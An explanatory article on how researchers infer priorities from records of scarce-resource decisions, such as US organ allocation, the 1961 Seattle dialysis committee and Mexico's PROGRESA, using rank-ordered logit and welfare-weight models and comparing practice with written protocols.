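# Inferring moral priorities from records of human decisions and auditing them against written rules

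## What are decision records and stated protocols?

A decision record is a stored account of a real choice. It shows whom an institution considered, what it knew about them, what it decided and, sometimes, the reason it gave. Hospitals, transplant networks and welfare agencies accumulate many of these records because they regularly have fewer organs, machines or housing places than people who need them. Most also have a stated protocol, which is a written rule, score or guideline for how staff should choose. Practice is what staff actually do, as shown in the records.

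Some researchers use the records to infer decision-makers' priorities, estimating how much weight they gave to a person's illness, age or time in the queue. Others compare the choices with the protocol. Both have to distinguish three things that people confuse in everyday talk: the principles an institution professes, the protocol it wrote to carry them out, and the choices people make.

Organ transplantation in the United States offers unusually clear examples of all three. *Allocation of organs*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the principles. Allocation policies must rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, and promote patients' access to transplantation. They must rank patients from most to least medically urgent, with some allowance for organs whose function technology can temporarily replace. They may not depend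 on where a patient lives or is listed, except as far as the other aims require.

None of that determines which of two patients gets a particular liver. The stated protocol is the set of detailed policies from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a public-private partnership that Congress established in 1984. Hospital transplant teams make the choices, along with organ procurement organizations, the nonprofits that recover organs from deceased donors and find recipients for them.

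### The path of a donated organ

A committee at the transplant hospital first decides whether a patient can join the waiting list. Many hospitals follow their own practices for this decision, as *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees* notes, so two similar patients may be treated differently before any national rule applies to them.

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that has long run the matching system, explains in *Is it really a list?* that a computer produces a new ranking of patients, called the match run, for each organ, so there is no single standing order. The computer first excludes candidates who are unsuitable because of blood type, body size or other medical factors, then ranks the rest by a formula specific to the organ. According to UNOS's *How we match organs*, the factors for a liver are medical urgency, distance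 from the donor hospital and whether the candidate is a child. Kidney candidates get priority for waiting time, for having once donated an organ themselves and for several other factors. Lung allocation combines urgency with the likelihood of surviving five years after the transplant.

The procurement organization then offers the organ to the candidates' hospitals in ranked order. The hospital of the highest-ranked candidate generally has one hour to review the donor's information and refuse or provisionally accept. If it refuses or does not answer, the offer passes to the next hospital, which has 30 minutes. *Organ Transplantation* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gives these limits and reports that when hospitals decline an offer on a patient's behalf, they generally do not tell the patient.

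Hospitals routinely decline organ offers. Husain, King and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, followed 280,041 US kidney candidates who received at least one offer between 2008 and 2015. Hospitals had first declined 84% of the transplanted kidneys for at least one candidate. Candidates who died waiting had received a median of 16 offers, almost the same as the median of 17 among those who received a deceased-donor kidney. Hospitals often decline hearts too. In one US study of 19,703 hearts, reviewed in *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, hospitals accepted 32.0% for the first-ranked candidate. After adjustment for donor, candidate and geography, the rate ranged from 12.3% at one hospital to 61.5% at another.

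Each of these steps leaves an entry. In the kidney-offer data behind *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Y marks an acceptance, N a refusal, Z a provisional acceptance and B a bypassed candidate. Hospitals also enter a reason for refusing. In the data that Husain and colleagues used, hospitals cited the quality of the organ or donor in 92.6% of refusals and a patient-related reason in only 2.6%. Even for the best tenth of kidneys, they cited quality in 87% of refusals. Yet surgeons transplanted every one of these kidneys into somebody else. The recorded reasons may still be true, since a kidney may suit one patient and not another, but Husain and colleagues read the pattern as a sign that hospitals set different thresholds for accepting kidneys.

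It also matters which cases a record includes. The data set of Husain and colleagues leaves out kidneys that nobody transplanted and candidates who ranked below the eventual recipient. The study of hospitals' "aggressiveness" does count refusals for such lower-ranked candidates as evidence that the hospital did not want the organ, although it had no chance of getting it for them. Even the unit being counted, the "offer", is unsettled. In January 2026 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, was still reviewing an administrative definition of it, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026).

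### Where the layers come apart

Principles and protocol can differ simply because rules take time to write. In 2018 the OPTN approved a framework called continuous distribution, intended to make allocation more equitable. GAO found that by December 2025 the OPTN had put the framework into force only for lungs.

Staff depart from the protocol when they allocate an organ out of sequence, giving it to someone lower on the match run without first offering it to those ranked higher. GAO cites an OPTN figure that 19% of allocations in 2024 were out of sequence.

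Decisions can also follow the protocol and still fall short of the principles. A hospital that declines 16 kidneys for a patient who then dies has broken no rule. The regulation requires the OPTN to preserve the hospital's right to decline, and when the government published the rule in the Federal Register (1999), it said it did not intend to interfere with the discretion of health professionals and patients in medical decisions. A compliance check would not assess whether those refusals made "the best use of donated organs."

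Discretion is the freedom to decide a case on its particulars, whether a rule allows it or a worker takes it. For example, a hospital that turns down a kidney uses discretion that the protocol grants it. A departure is a decision that differs from the one the protocol would have produced. Where researchers have no usable protocol, they compare the decision with the one that a baseline rule inferred from the records would have produced. A procurement organization departs from the protocol when it sends the kidney straight to the fortieth name on the list.

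*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, gives the standard account of why social workers, police officers, teachers and others who deal with the public face to face have so much discretion. Legislators and senior officials write the policy, but what a citizen receives depends on what these workers do, so Lipsky counted them as policymakers too. They work with too few resources, under constant pressure to appear to be meeting their targets, and with clients who often had no choice about coming. On this view, a gap between rule and practice is a normal result of the job. It may hide favouritism, or it may be the only way to make a general rule fit a case that its drafters never imagined.

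Homelessness services fit the description well. The computer scientist Sanmay Das writes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022) that these services aim to help the most vulnerable first in most of the United States, and that they identify them sometimes by a score and sometimes by a case officer's judgment. Caseworkers' records from St. Louis, for example, let researchers look for the unwritten rules in such judgments.

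The score itself can also reflect human discretion. A liver transplant candidate's urgency score normally comes from MELD, a formula that measures the severity of liver disease. A hospital that thinks the formula understates a patient's need can ask a national review board for an exception. Under OPTN policy, if the board doesn't decide within 21 days, the candidate gets the score the hospital requested. A researcher who sees only the final score would mistake the hospital's requested score for one the formula calculated.

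### Principles of local justice

Institutions that ration things disagree about what should count in deciding who gets them. The social theorist Jon Elster named the study of their answers "local justice". Das, following Elster's 1992 book, stresses that the ethics of one setting need not carry over to another, and that a series of decisions that each look just may still leave one group badly off overall.

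Some of the principles ignore how much good the resource will do. A queue gives priority to those who have waited longest, and a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Institutions have also allocated resources by status, age, sex, power and influence. Three other principles depend on a person's welfare, which Das writes as a number, *w*. An institution can choose the person with the lowest *w* before the allocation (greatest need), the highest *w* after it (best result), or the largest difference between the two (largest gain). This difference is the person's expected benefit, or how much better off they are likely to be with the resource than without it.

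An invented example shows how much decision records and stated protocols can differ. One organ is available, four patients could use it, and *w* is the number of years each patient can expect to live.

| Patient | Years without the organ | Years with it | Gain | Months waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 | 30 |

The organ would go to A under a rule of greatest need, B under largest gain, C under best result and D under the queue, while under a lottery it could go to any of them. Without the organ, the four can expect 17 years between them. Giving it to B raises that total to 24, while giving it to C, who would end up best off, raises it only to 21. The best result for the recipient and the best result for the group are therefore different aims, though they are easy to confuse.

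No single principle takes priority in every setting. Battlefield triage favors the people who would gain most from treatment, so it passes over both those who will recover without help and those who cannot be saved. Organ allocation systems commonly put the sickest patients first, even where giving healthier patients earlier transplants might do more good overall. One reason to accept that loss, according to Das, is that people who see the sickest passed over come to feel that they too could be abandoned, which damages social cohesion.

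Researchers who design allocation algorithms also have to pick a principle. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers and found that those on healthcare and disasters mostly put the vulnerable first, while those on transplantation mostly pursued the best outcome. Only about a third of the 75 papers discussed the ethics of their chosen goal.

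### Seattle: choosing without a rule

In the summer of 1961, seven people in Seattle began to decide who would get long-term kidney dialysis, then a new and very scarce treatment. They were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. Doctors first screened out the medically unsuitable. One of the doctors told the journalist Shana Alexander of *Life* magazine that they gave the committee no guidelines for choosing among the rest (Alexander, 1962). The members listed factors to consider, including age, sex, dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential". They did not say how much weight each should have, so the list alone did not determine which candidate to choose.

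In a meeting that Alexander reconstructed from the members' memories, they had two places for five candidates. They compared one man's six children with another candidate's two, and a chemist's education with a businessman's church work. The places went to the businessman and the father of six. The lawyer told her that in theory a man's contribution to society should decide, but he doubted that he would give more weight to a great symphony than to the needs of a woman with six children.

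Christopher Blagg, a former head of the Seattle kidney center, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee considered 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60. Its decisions still formed a pattern. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes highly conventional standards, with married men with children preferred to unmarried men, and Das cites a later judgment that the committee relied heavily on social worth and economic status. Because the committee had no protocol, critics could not show that it had departed from one and could only describe what it did and argue that it was wrong.

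### Ten invented decisions

Suppose a hospital has a written rule, "sickest first", and a log of ten decisions about which of two patients would get an organ. The log lists each patient's urgency and the distance from their home to the hospital. Urgency runs from 0 to 40, and a higher score means a sicker patient.

| Decision | Sicker patient | Less sick patient | Who got the organ |
|---|---|---|---|
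| 1 | urgency 34, 20 miles | urgency 28, 90 miles | sicker |
| 2 | urgency 31, 15 miles | urgency 22, 60 miles | sicker |
| 3 | urgency 38, 120 miles | urgency 25, 30 miles | sicker |
| 4 | urgency 29, 40 miles | urgency 27, 75 miles | sicker |
| 5 | urgency 30, 210 miles | urgency 28, 10 miles | less sick |
| 6 | urgency 36, 25 miles | urgency 30, 140 miles | sicker |
| 7 | urgency 33, 80 miles | urgency 21, 35 miles | sicker |
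| 8 | urgency 27, 30 miles | urgency 20, 55 miles | sicker |
| 9 | urgency 26, 180 miles | urgency 24, 15 miles | less sick |
| 10 | urgency 35, 95 miles | urgency 26, 50 miles | sicker |

Eight decisions follow the rule. In decisions 5 and 9 the organ went to a less sick patient who lived nearer. An auditor would correctly report 80% compliance and two departures, but that figure slightly overstates the evidence that the hospital follows the rule. In five of the ten cases the sicker patient was also the nearer one, so a hospital that actually followed "nearest first" would have made the same choice. "Nearest first" would match seven of the ten decisions overall. The sicker patient lived further away only in decisions 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and the organ went to the sicker patient in three of these and to the nearer patient in two. The nearer patient received it when the two were almost equally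 sick and the sicker one lived more than 150 miles further away.

All of this is description, and anyone with the log can check it. Saying that the staff *value* nearness goes further, because it is a claim about their reasons, which the log does not record. They may have doubted that a patient 210 miles away could arrive in time, and so used distance to judge the chance of a good result, or they may have preferred local people.

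Ten thousand more entries of the same kind would not establish that nearness *should* count, because that is a moral claim. With a computer, it is easy to move from describing decisions to prescribing them without noticing. A model fitted to this log would probably give distance some weight, because that helps it reproduce decisions 5 and 9. If the hospital then used the model to rank its next patients, a summary of what the staff had done would become the rule for what they do next, without anyone having argued that the rule was a good one. Das cites the Seattle committee as a warning that a system trained on the preferences of people like its seven members could carry their biases forward.

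## How are priorities estimated from past rankings?

To put numbers on the priorities in a log like the hospital's, researchers suppose that whoever decides gives each candidate a score and picks the highest. Nobody observes the score itself. Part of it depends on the candidate's recorded characteristics, each multiplied by a weight. The rest is an error term, which covers everything else that moved the decision, such as facts missing from the record or a slip of judgment. For candidate *j* in the hospital's log, the score would be

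$$u_j = v_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad v_j = \beta_1 \times \text{urgency}_j + \beta_2 \times \text{distance}_j$$

Here *u* is the whole score, *v* is the part that the record explains, and ε is the error. The two betas are the weights that researchers estimate from the record. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, like many other works, calls this a random utility model.

### Choosing between two patients

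Patient A comes out ahead of patient B when A's whole score is higher. That happens when the difference between the errors, ε_B − ε_A, is smaller than the difference between the explained scores, v_A − v_B. How often it happens depends on how the errors vary. The logit model assumes that they are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, as notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, set out, and so

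$$P(A \text{ above } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

The odds of A over B are therefore *e* raised to the difference in scores. Equal scores give each patient an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Researchers choose this error distribution mostly because it makes the computation easy, according to the manual for *cmrologit*, a command in the widely used statistics package Stata. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) points out that other error distributions lead to other ranking models.

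Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A first model of the hospital's ten decisions can use a single characteristic, being the sicker of the two patients. The organ went to the sicker patient eight times. With a weight of zero, each patient has a 50% chance of being chosen, and the probability of the log is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A weight of 1.39 gives the sicker patient an 80% chance each time and raises the probability of the log to 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.7%. A weight of 2.20 gives the sicker patient a 90% chance and lowers the probability of the log to about 0.4%. The estimate is 1.39 because no other weight makes the log more probable.

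When the model includes both urgency points and miles, the ten decisions give only a range for the exchange rate between them. In decision 3, a lead of 13 points outweighed 90 extra miles, so one point must be worth at least about 7 miles. In decision 9, a lead of 2 points failed to outweigh 165 extra miles, so one point can't be worth more than about 82. Any rate between 7 and 82 miles reproduces all ten decisions. Because the fit is perfect, scaling up both weights by the same factor always makes the log more probable, so there are no finite best weights.

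In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in rankings of fixed items such as athletes, where it can arise if one group never loses to the rest. Their software adds invented comparisons with a hypothetical item, which keeps the estimates finite and pulls them towards equality. Ten decisions are too few to estimate much from, but a longer log wouldn't always solve the problem. It would occur in a log of any length if the decision-maker always followed a rule with exactly the form of the model.

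### From pairs to ranked lists

A match run can rank hundreds of candidates. The rank-ordered logit handles this by treating a list as a series of choices: the first-ranked candidate from everyone, the second from everyone left, and so on down. At each step, the probability of choosing candidate *i* from the set *S* of those who remain is

$$P(i \text{ next}) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{v_j}}$$

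The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these terms. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to the pairwise one.

Suppose three candidates are waiting, and the weights are 0.1 for each urgency point and −0.01 for each mile.

| Candidate | Urgency | Miles | Score *v* | *e* to the power *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 38 | 80 | 3.8 − 0.8 = 3.0 | 20.09 |
| Q | 30 | 100 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 7.39 |
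| R | 36 | 260 | 3.6 − 2.6 = 1.0 | 2.72 |

The chance that P comes first is 20.09 divided by the total of 30.19, or 0.665. With P removed, the chance that Q ranks above R is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.731. Multiplying the two gives the ranking P, Q, R a probability of 0.486.

Halving the weight on distance changes the scores to 3.4, 2.5 and 2.3 and lowers the probability of the same ranking to 0.316. R is sicker than Q but far away, so ranking Q above R is evidence that distance matters a good deal. The software looks for the weights that make the full set of rankings most probable.

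A single ranked list can provide many observations. Shira (2026), in *Survey Statistics*, notes that a ranking of three alternatives amounts to two observations. By the same reasoning, a ranked list of 402 candidates amounts to 401. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, trace the method through economics and marketing, where researchers had applied it to people's rankings of cars and business schools. The method is also called exploded logit and, in its basic form, Plackett–Luce. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) still calls it the standard regression model for rankings, and *PRISM-X* (2026) applies it to people's rankings of AI models.

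Allison and Christakis applied this method to a moral question. They asked physicians to rank eight kinds of life support by how likely they would be to withdraw each one, and analysed 413 usable replies. The physicians were most likely to withdraw blood products and least likely to withdraw intravenous fluids. The odds of preferring to withdraw blood products rather than antibiotics were 2.69 to 1. When Allison and Christakis replaced the treatments' names in the analysis with expert ratings of their characteristics, they found that physicians preferred to withdraw treatments that were scarce, expensive and invasive, and those whose withdrawal brought death quickly. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, but the arithmetic is the same for recorded decisions.

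### Assumptions behind the weights

The formula assumes that the odds between two candidates don't depend on who else is on the list, a property that statisticians call independence from irrelevant alternatives. In an example from Stata's manual, the best of ten fictitious job applicants has a 46% chance of coming first. If only she and two weaker applicants are available, her chance rises to 71.5%, which is 46% divided by the sum of the three applicants' original chances. A committee that likes to spread its places between hospitals would break the independence assumption, because choosing a patient from one hospital would make it favour patients from others. Allison and Christakis think the model is still a reasonable approximation in many such cases, since alternative models are hard to compute or to estimate from the data.

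The model also assumes that the same weights apply at every rank, although people may take less care over the eighth place than the first. When Allison and Christakis estimated separate weights for the physicians' top four places and for the rest, the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. Carelessness would have drawn the later weights towards zero, and they found little sign of this. They add that differences between physicians could cause the two sets to differ.

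Reversing a ranking so that it runs from worst to best changes the sizes of the estimated weights as well as their signs, because the extreme-value curve is lopsided. In Stata's job example, the weight on good grades is 1.98 in one direction and −1.21 in the other. The manual suggests that such differences usually aren't important and gives no general advice on which direction to prefer.

The size of a weight has no meaning by itself, because the model estimates it relative to the size of the error. If one hospital's weights are all twice another's, the first may care more about everything in the record, or it may be more consistent. Stata's manual warns that comparing weights between groups makes sense only if the omitted factors matter equally in each. The ratio of two weights from the same model avoids this problem because the error size cancels out. For example, a ratio can show how many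 miles count as much as one point of urgency.

### The 2018 lung match runs

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), mainly from UNOS and the research institute RTI, estimated such exchange rates for lungs in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. The OPTN wanted to replace its lung rule with a points system. According to UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, the team first wanted to know what the existing rule would look like in points.

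That rule sorted candidates into 36 categories, in a fixed order, by distance, age and blood type. It drew six zones around the donor's hospital, with boundaries at 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 nautical miles, and ranked everyone in a nearer zone ahead of everyone in a farther one. It measured distance to the candidate's transplant hospital, not their home. Within a zone, it sorted candidates by age group and by whether their blood type was identical to the donor's or merely compatible. For lungs from adult donors, candidates aged 12 or over came before younger children. Within a category, the rule ranked candidates aged 12 or over by the lung allocation score (LAS), which runs from 0 to 100. The LAS combines a patient's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant. It counts survival without a transplant twice as heavily, so it mostly measures urgency.

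A computer produced these lists before any hospital turned down an offer or any procurement organization skipped a name, so the study estimates the protocol's priorities, not how hospitals and procurement organizations acted on them. This makes it a good test of the method, because anyone can compare the estimates with the rule that generated the data. Stewart and colleagues say that earlier researchers had applied such models to human choices, and that it was unusual to apply one to the output of a fixed algorithm.

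They used 6,466 match runs from 2018 for the lungs of 5,913 adult donors. The average run ranked 402 candidates, which made 2,602,794 ranked entries in all, with many people appearing in several runs. The explained part of the score had four terms:

$$v = 0.040 \times \text{LAS} - 0.007 \times \text{distance} - 1.601 \times \text{child} + 1.008 \times \text{blood}$$

Distance is in nautical miles. "Child" is 1 for a candidate under 12 and 0 for anyone else. "Blood" is 1 for an identical type and −1 for any other, so the difference in effect between them is 2.016. Dividing each effect by 0.007 converts it to nautical miles.

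| Change in the candidate | Change in score | Equivalent in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| LAS lower by 25 points | −1.000 | 143 farther away |
| Under 12 instead of 12 or over | −1.601 | 229 farther away |
| Blood type compatible instead of identical | −2.016 | 288 farther away |

So 25 points of LAS offset about 143 nautical miles. Stewart and colleagues give the figure as 142.857, but they calculated it from weights rounded to three decimal places, which don't support that much precision. A distance weight that rounds to 0.007 could be anything from 0.0065 to 0.0075. Allowing for rounding in both weights, the offset could be anywhere from about 132 to 156 nautical miles.

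A second model was fitted to 534 match runs for donors under 18, where the rule favoured children. As expected, the weight on being under 12 changed sign, to +1.946, while 25 LAS points were equivalent to 136 miles, close to the adult figure. The method evidently detects whether a group is favoured or disfavoured.

To see how well the formula reproduced the rule, Stewart and colleagues re-ranked the candidates in 2,359 of the adult runs by their fitted scores and compared the result with the original order. One of their main measures was Kendall's tau, which is the share of candidate pairs in the same order on both lists minus the share in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.803, which means that about 90% of pairs were in the same order. At that average, roughly 8,000 of the 80,601 pairs in a list of 402 people would be reversed. In the worst run, tau was 0.273, with more than a third of pairs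 reversed.

The team had also used these runs to estimate the weights, so they don't show how well the formula would work on new lists. Tau counts a swap between the first and second candidates the same as a swap between the 301st and 302nd, although hospitals receive offers from the top of the list down and a mistake near the top matters far more.

### Two patients near a boundary

Stewart and colleagues work through a case in which the formula and the rule give different results. Two adults with the donor's blood type are waiting for the same lungs.

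| Patient | LAS | Nautical miles | Place under the rule | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 200 | 1st | 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 = 1.608 |
| B | 90 | 251 | 2nd | 3.600 − 1.757 + 1.008 = 2.851 |

B is much sicker than A, but B's hospital is one mile outside the 250-mile boundary, so A always comes first under the rule. The fitted scores put B ahead by 1.243, which corresponds to a 78% chance of ranking above A when the true chance is zero. Moving B's hospital two miles closer would put B first under the rule too, but would change B's score by only 0.014.

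The formula can also misrank patients well inside a zone. For example, one patient might have an LAS of 45 at 10 miles and another an LAS of 50 at 240 miles, both adults with identical blood types. They are in the same zone, where distance doesn't affect priority, so the rule places the second patient first. In the formula, the extra 230 miles lower that patient's score by 1.61 and the five extra LAS points raise it by only 0.20, so the first patient ranks well ahead.

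According to Stewart and colleagues, this is because the 2018 rule treated distance as infinitely important between zones and unimportant within them, and the weight of −0.007 is a blend of the two. They chose a straight line because it is easy to interpret and suits a points system. No official decided that 25 points were worth 143 miles, and no pair of patients was ranked on that basis, because that exchange rate is an average over millions of comparisons in which the real rate was either zero or infinite.

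The error term also doesn't have its usual meaning here. The computer made no slips and had no unrecorded reasons beyond a few details that the team left out, such as waiting time, which mostly broke ties. Nearly all of the "error" comes from fitting a straight line to a rule that has steps. A formula with steps could have matched the rule much better. Among adults with the same blood type, for instance, subtracting 1,000 from the LAS for each zone farther out gives the 2018 order exactly, apart from ties. But a model with the right steps would fit perfectly, and its estimated weights would then grow without limit, as with the hospital's ten decisions.

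More data would not have fixed the mismatch. The standard error of the distance weight is below 0.001, which shows that the slope of the line is precise, but not whether a line is the right shape. A large data set does allow a more flexible model, and *Generalized Engression Models* proposes one. In its simulations, the straight-line model did better with 500 rankings even though its shape was wrong, but with 10,000 rankings the flexible model was ahead on all four measures of accuracy. The drawback of a flexible model is that a curve or a staircase has no single exchange rate to report.

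The lung allocation rule is written down, so anyone can look it up and see what went wrong. If the zones had instead been a committee's unwritten habit, a researcher with its records would have found the same 143 miles and the same agreement of 0.80. The researcher might well have attributed the reversed pairs to inconsistent judgment, even though the committee had always followed its own rule. One way to check is to compare decisions just on either side of a suspected cutoff, where priority would jump if there were a hard boundary but change little if it varied smoothly.

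The OPTN wanted this smoothness partly to stop a single mile from outweighing 40 points of LAS. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the composite score that replaced the zones was approved in March 2023. Reversing A and B may improve on the old policy, but it is still an error in a description of that policy.

### Which attribute matters most?

Stewart and colleagues concluded that distance was the most important attribute in the 2018 rule. The distance weight of 0.007 can't be compared directly with the weight of 0.040, because the first is per mile and the second is per point. Measured in hundreds of miles, the distance weight would be 0.7. To compare the attributes, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each weight by the difference between the attribute's best and worst values in the data.

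Distance ranged from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, which gives 30.9 points. The LAS went up to 96.23, which gives 3.8 points. Blood type gives 2.0 and age 1.6. On this measure, distance is about eight times as important as medical priority. James Alcorn of UNOS recalled that "many folks were shocked to see how heavily it was weighted."

The result depends heavily on the 4,415-mile figure. With the same weights but only candidates within 500 miles of the donor, distance is worth at most 3.5, slightly less than the LAS. Within 250 miles it is worth at most 1.75 and drops to third place, behind blood type. Distance and the LAS change places at about 550 miles. Refitting the model to nearby candidates alone would also change the weights. Inside the first zone, where the rule ignored distance, the weight on distance should be close to zero.

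Which factor is "most important" therefore depends on both the rule and the candidates being ranked. If all the patients on a list are equally sick, urgency can't separate them, however heavily the rule weights it. For a person on the waiting list, it is more useful to know how much their place would change if their LAS rose by 10 points, or if they registered at a nearer hospital. Under the 2018 rule, the effect of changing hospitals depended on whether the move crossed a zone boundary.

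## Was a group favoured, or expected to benefit more?

Weights estimated from a ranking show who tends to come first, but not why. A hospital that puts children ahead of adults for organ transplants may care more about children, or it may care about everyone equally and expect children to gain more years of life. A critic of the hospital needs to know which reason explains its choices, because people who agree about who would gain most can still disagree about whose gains should count for more.

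Suppose a cash programme would make each household in group X better off by 10 units and each household in group Y by 4, at the same cost. An agency that wants the largest weighted total ranks X first whenever

$$10\,w_X > 4\,w_Y, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{w_X}{w_Y} > 0.4$$

where the two *w*'s are welfare weights, or how much one unit of gain counts in each group. An agency that counted X's gains double would put X first. So would an agency that counted everyone's gains equally, and so would one that counted X's gains at half the value of Y's. A rank-ordered logit that used only group membership would find that X had priority in all three cases. The opposite ranking would be more informative, because an agency puts Y first only if it counts Y's gains at more than 2.5 times X's.

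The range narrows when gains differ within each group. Suppose an X household with a gain of 6 ranks above a Y household with a gain of 4, but an X household with a gain of 5 ranks below that Y household. The first comparison puts the ratio above 0.67 and the second puts it below 0.8, so the agency counts X's gains for less, even if it ranks most X households above Y households. This inference requires an estimate of each household's gain, which the decision record rarely contains. It also assumes that whatever makes one X household gain more than another has no effect on how much the agency cares about them.

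### From gains to weights

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turned this comparison into a method with two steps. They first use an experiment to predict how much each household would gain from a programme, on several outcomes. Then they look for the weights that, combined with those gains, best reproduce the ranking. The value of including household *i* is

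$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔS_i | what including household *i* adds to the weighted total |
| x_i | the household's characteristics that may affect how much its gains count |
| w(x_i) | the welfare weight of a household with those characteristics |
| Δv_ij | the predicted effect of the programme on outcome *j* in household *i* |
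| b_j | the value of one unit of outcome *j* |
| a | the value of including a household whatever the effect on measured outcomes |

The model ranks households by ΔS plus an error term, and is estimated with a rank-ordered logit. Each characteristic multiplies a household's welfare weight by some factor, and the results give the natural logarithm of that factor, so zero means the characteristic makes no difference and a negative number means it lowers the weight.

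Without a further restriction, the formula could fit any ranking with every *b* set to zero and *a* set to 1. The gains would then play no part, and the welfare weights alone would determine the ranking, as in the ordinary ranking model. Björkegren and colleagues therefore let the welfare weight depend on only five characteristics: income, household size, and the household head's age, schooling and indigenous status. The predicted gains also depend on finer details, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 live in the household. They assume that these details affect how much a household benefits but not its welfare weight. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

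### The PROGRESA audit

Mexico's federal government launched PROGRESA, a cash transfer programme, in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, worth about $20 at the time, on condition that they kept up regular doctor's visits, school attendance or both. About 99% of enrolled households met the conditions. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. To build the score, they classified each household as poor or not by its income per person, then created a formula to predict that classification from characteristics such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings reviewed the lists and changed a few entries.

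The government introduced the programme in stages, which created an experiment. It randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in the summer of 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues studied the ranking of 7,767 households that had at least one child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. They estimated the gains using November 1999 survey data on 6,784 potentially eligible households.

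On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16% (0.149 on the log scale, standard error 0.015). It reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child (standard error 0.051) and barely changed missed school days, which fell by 0.005 per child (standard error 0.028). The effects varied widely. Most of the predicted effects on log consumption lie between −0.1 and 0.4, and indigenous households gained more than others.

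The second column of the table below shows the priority of each characteristic in the original ranking, before accounting for gains. The next two columns show the welfare weights implied by the original score and by a revised score from 2003. The last column shows what Mexican residents said they wanted in 2023.

| Characteristic | Priority in original ranking | Implied weight, original score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
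|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Log income | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Being indigenous multiplied a household's estimated priority by about 1.83 (*e*^0.606). After adjustment for gains, the implied welfare weight of an indigenous household is 16% below that of a similar non-indigenous household, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 20% below. The estimates for the other four characteristics keep their signs and most of their size. Poorer, larger and less educated households received higher priority than their gains would explain.

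A household with a lower weight can still rank higher if it is expected to gain more. Suppose the payment would raise log consumption by 0.30 in an indigenous household and by 0.10 in a non-indigenous one, and the two are otherwise alike. The estimated value of *b* for log consumption is 6.07, and the model fixes *a* at 1. Leaving aside the small terms for schooling and health, the indigenous household scores 0.84 × (6.07 × 0.30 + 1), or 2.37, and the non-indigenous household scores 6.07 × 0.10 + 1, or 1.61.

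Björkegren and colleagues also calculated how households would rank if they all had the same welfare weight and the outcome values stayed as estimated. Indigenous status would then have counted for roughly four times as much, relative to income, as it did. In a summary for general readers, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), they argue that a critic who accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism would be overlooking part of the explanation.

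### Which gains counted?

The outcome values need more careful interpretation, because families already spend their money as they think best. An agency that trusted families' judgment would value the extra money, through *a*, and attach no further value to what they did with it. If *b* differs from zero for something a family chooses, the agency values that thing differently from the family, which economists call paternalism.

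For log consumption, *b* is clearly positive, at 6.07 (95% interval 4.04 to 7.19). The estimates for a missed school day, −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03), and a sick day, −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56), are much less certain. Together they account for less than 1% of the average household's value in the model, although PROGRESA's policy documents stressed the health and education of poor children. Officials may still have cared about these aims, since both estimates should be near zero if officials valued health and schooling just as parents did.

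The large value on consumption also has more than one possible explanation. Designers might have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and therefore preferred households that would spend the transfer instead of saving it. Or officials may have favoured households that showed signs of need not recorded in the data. If needy households also spend more of a transfer, this preference for need would appear in the model as a value on consumption. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise including any characteristic that might signal need in the welfare weight.

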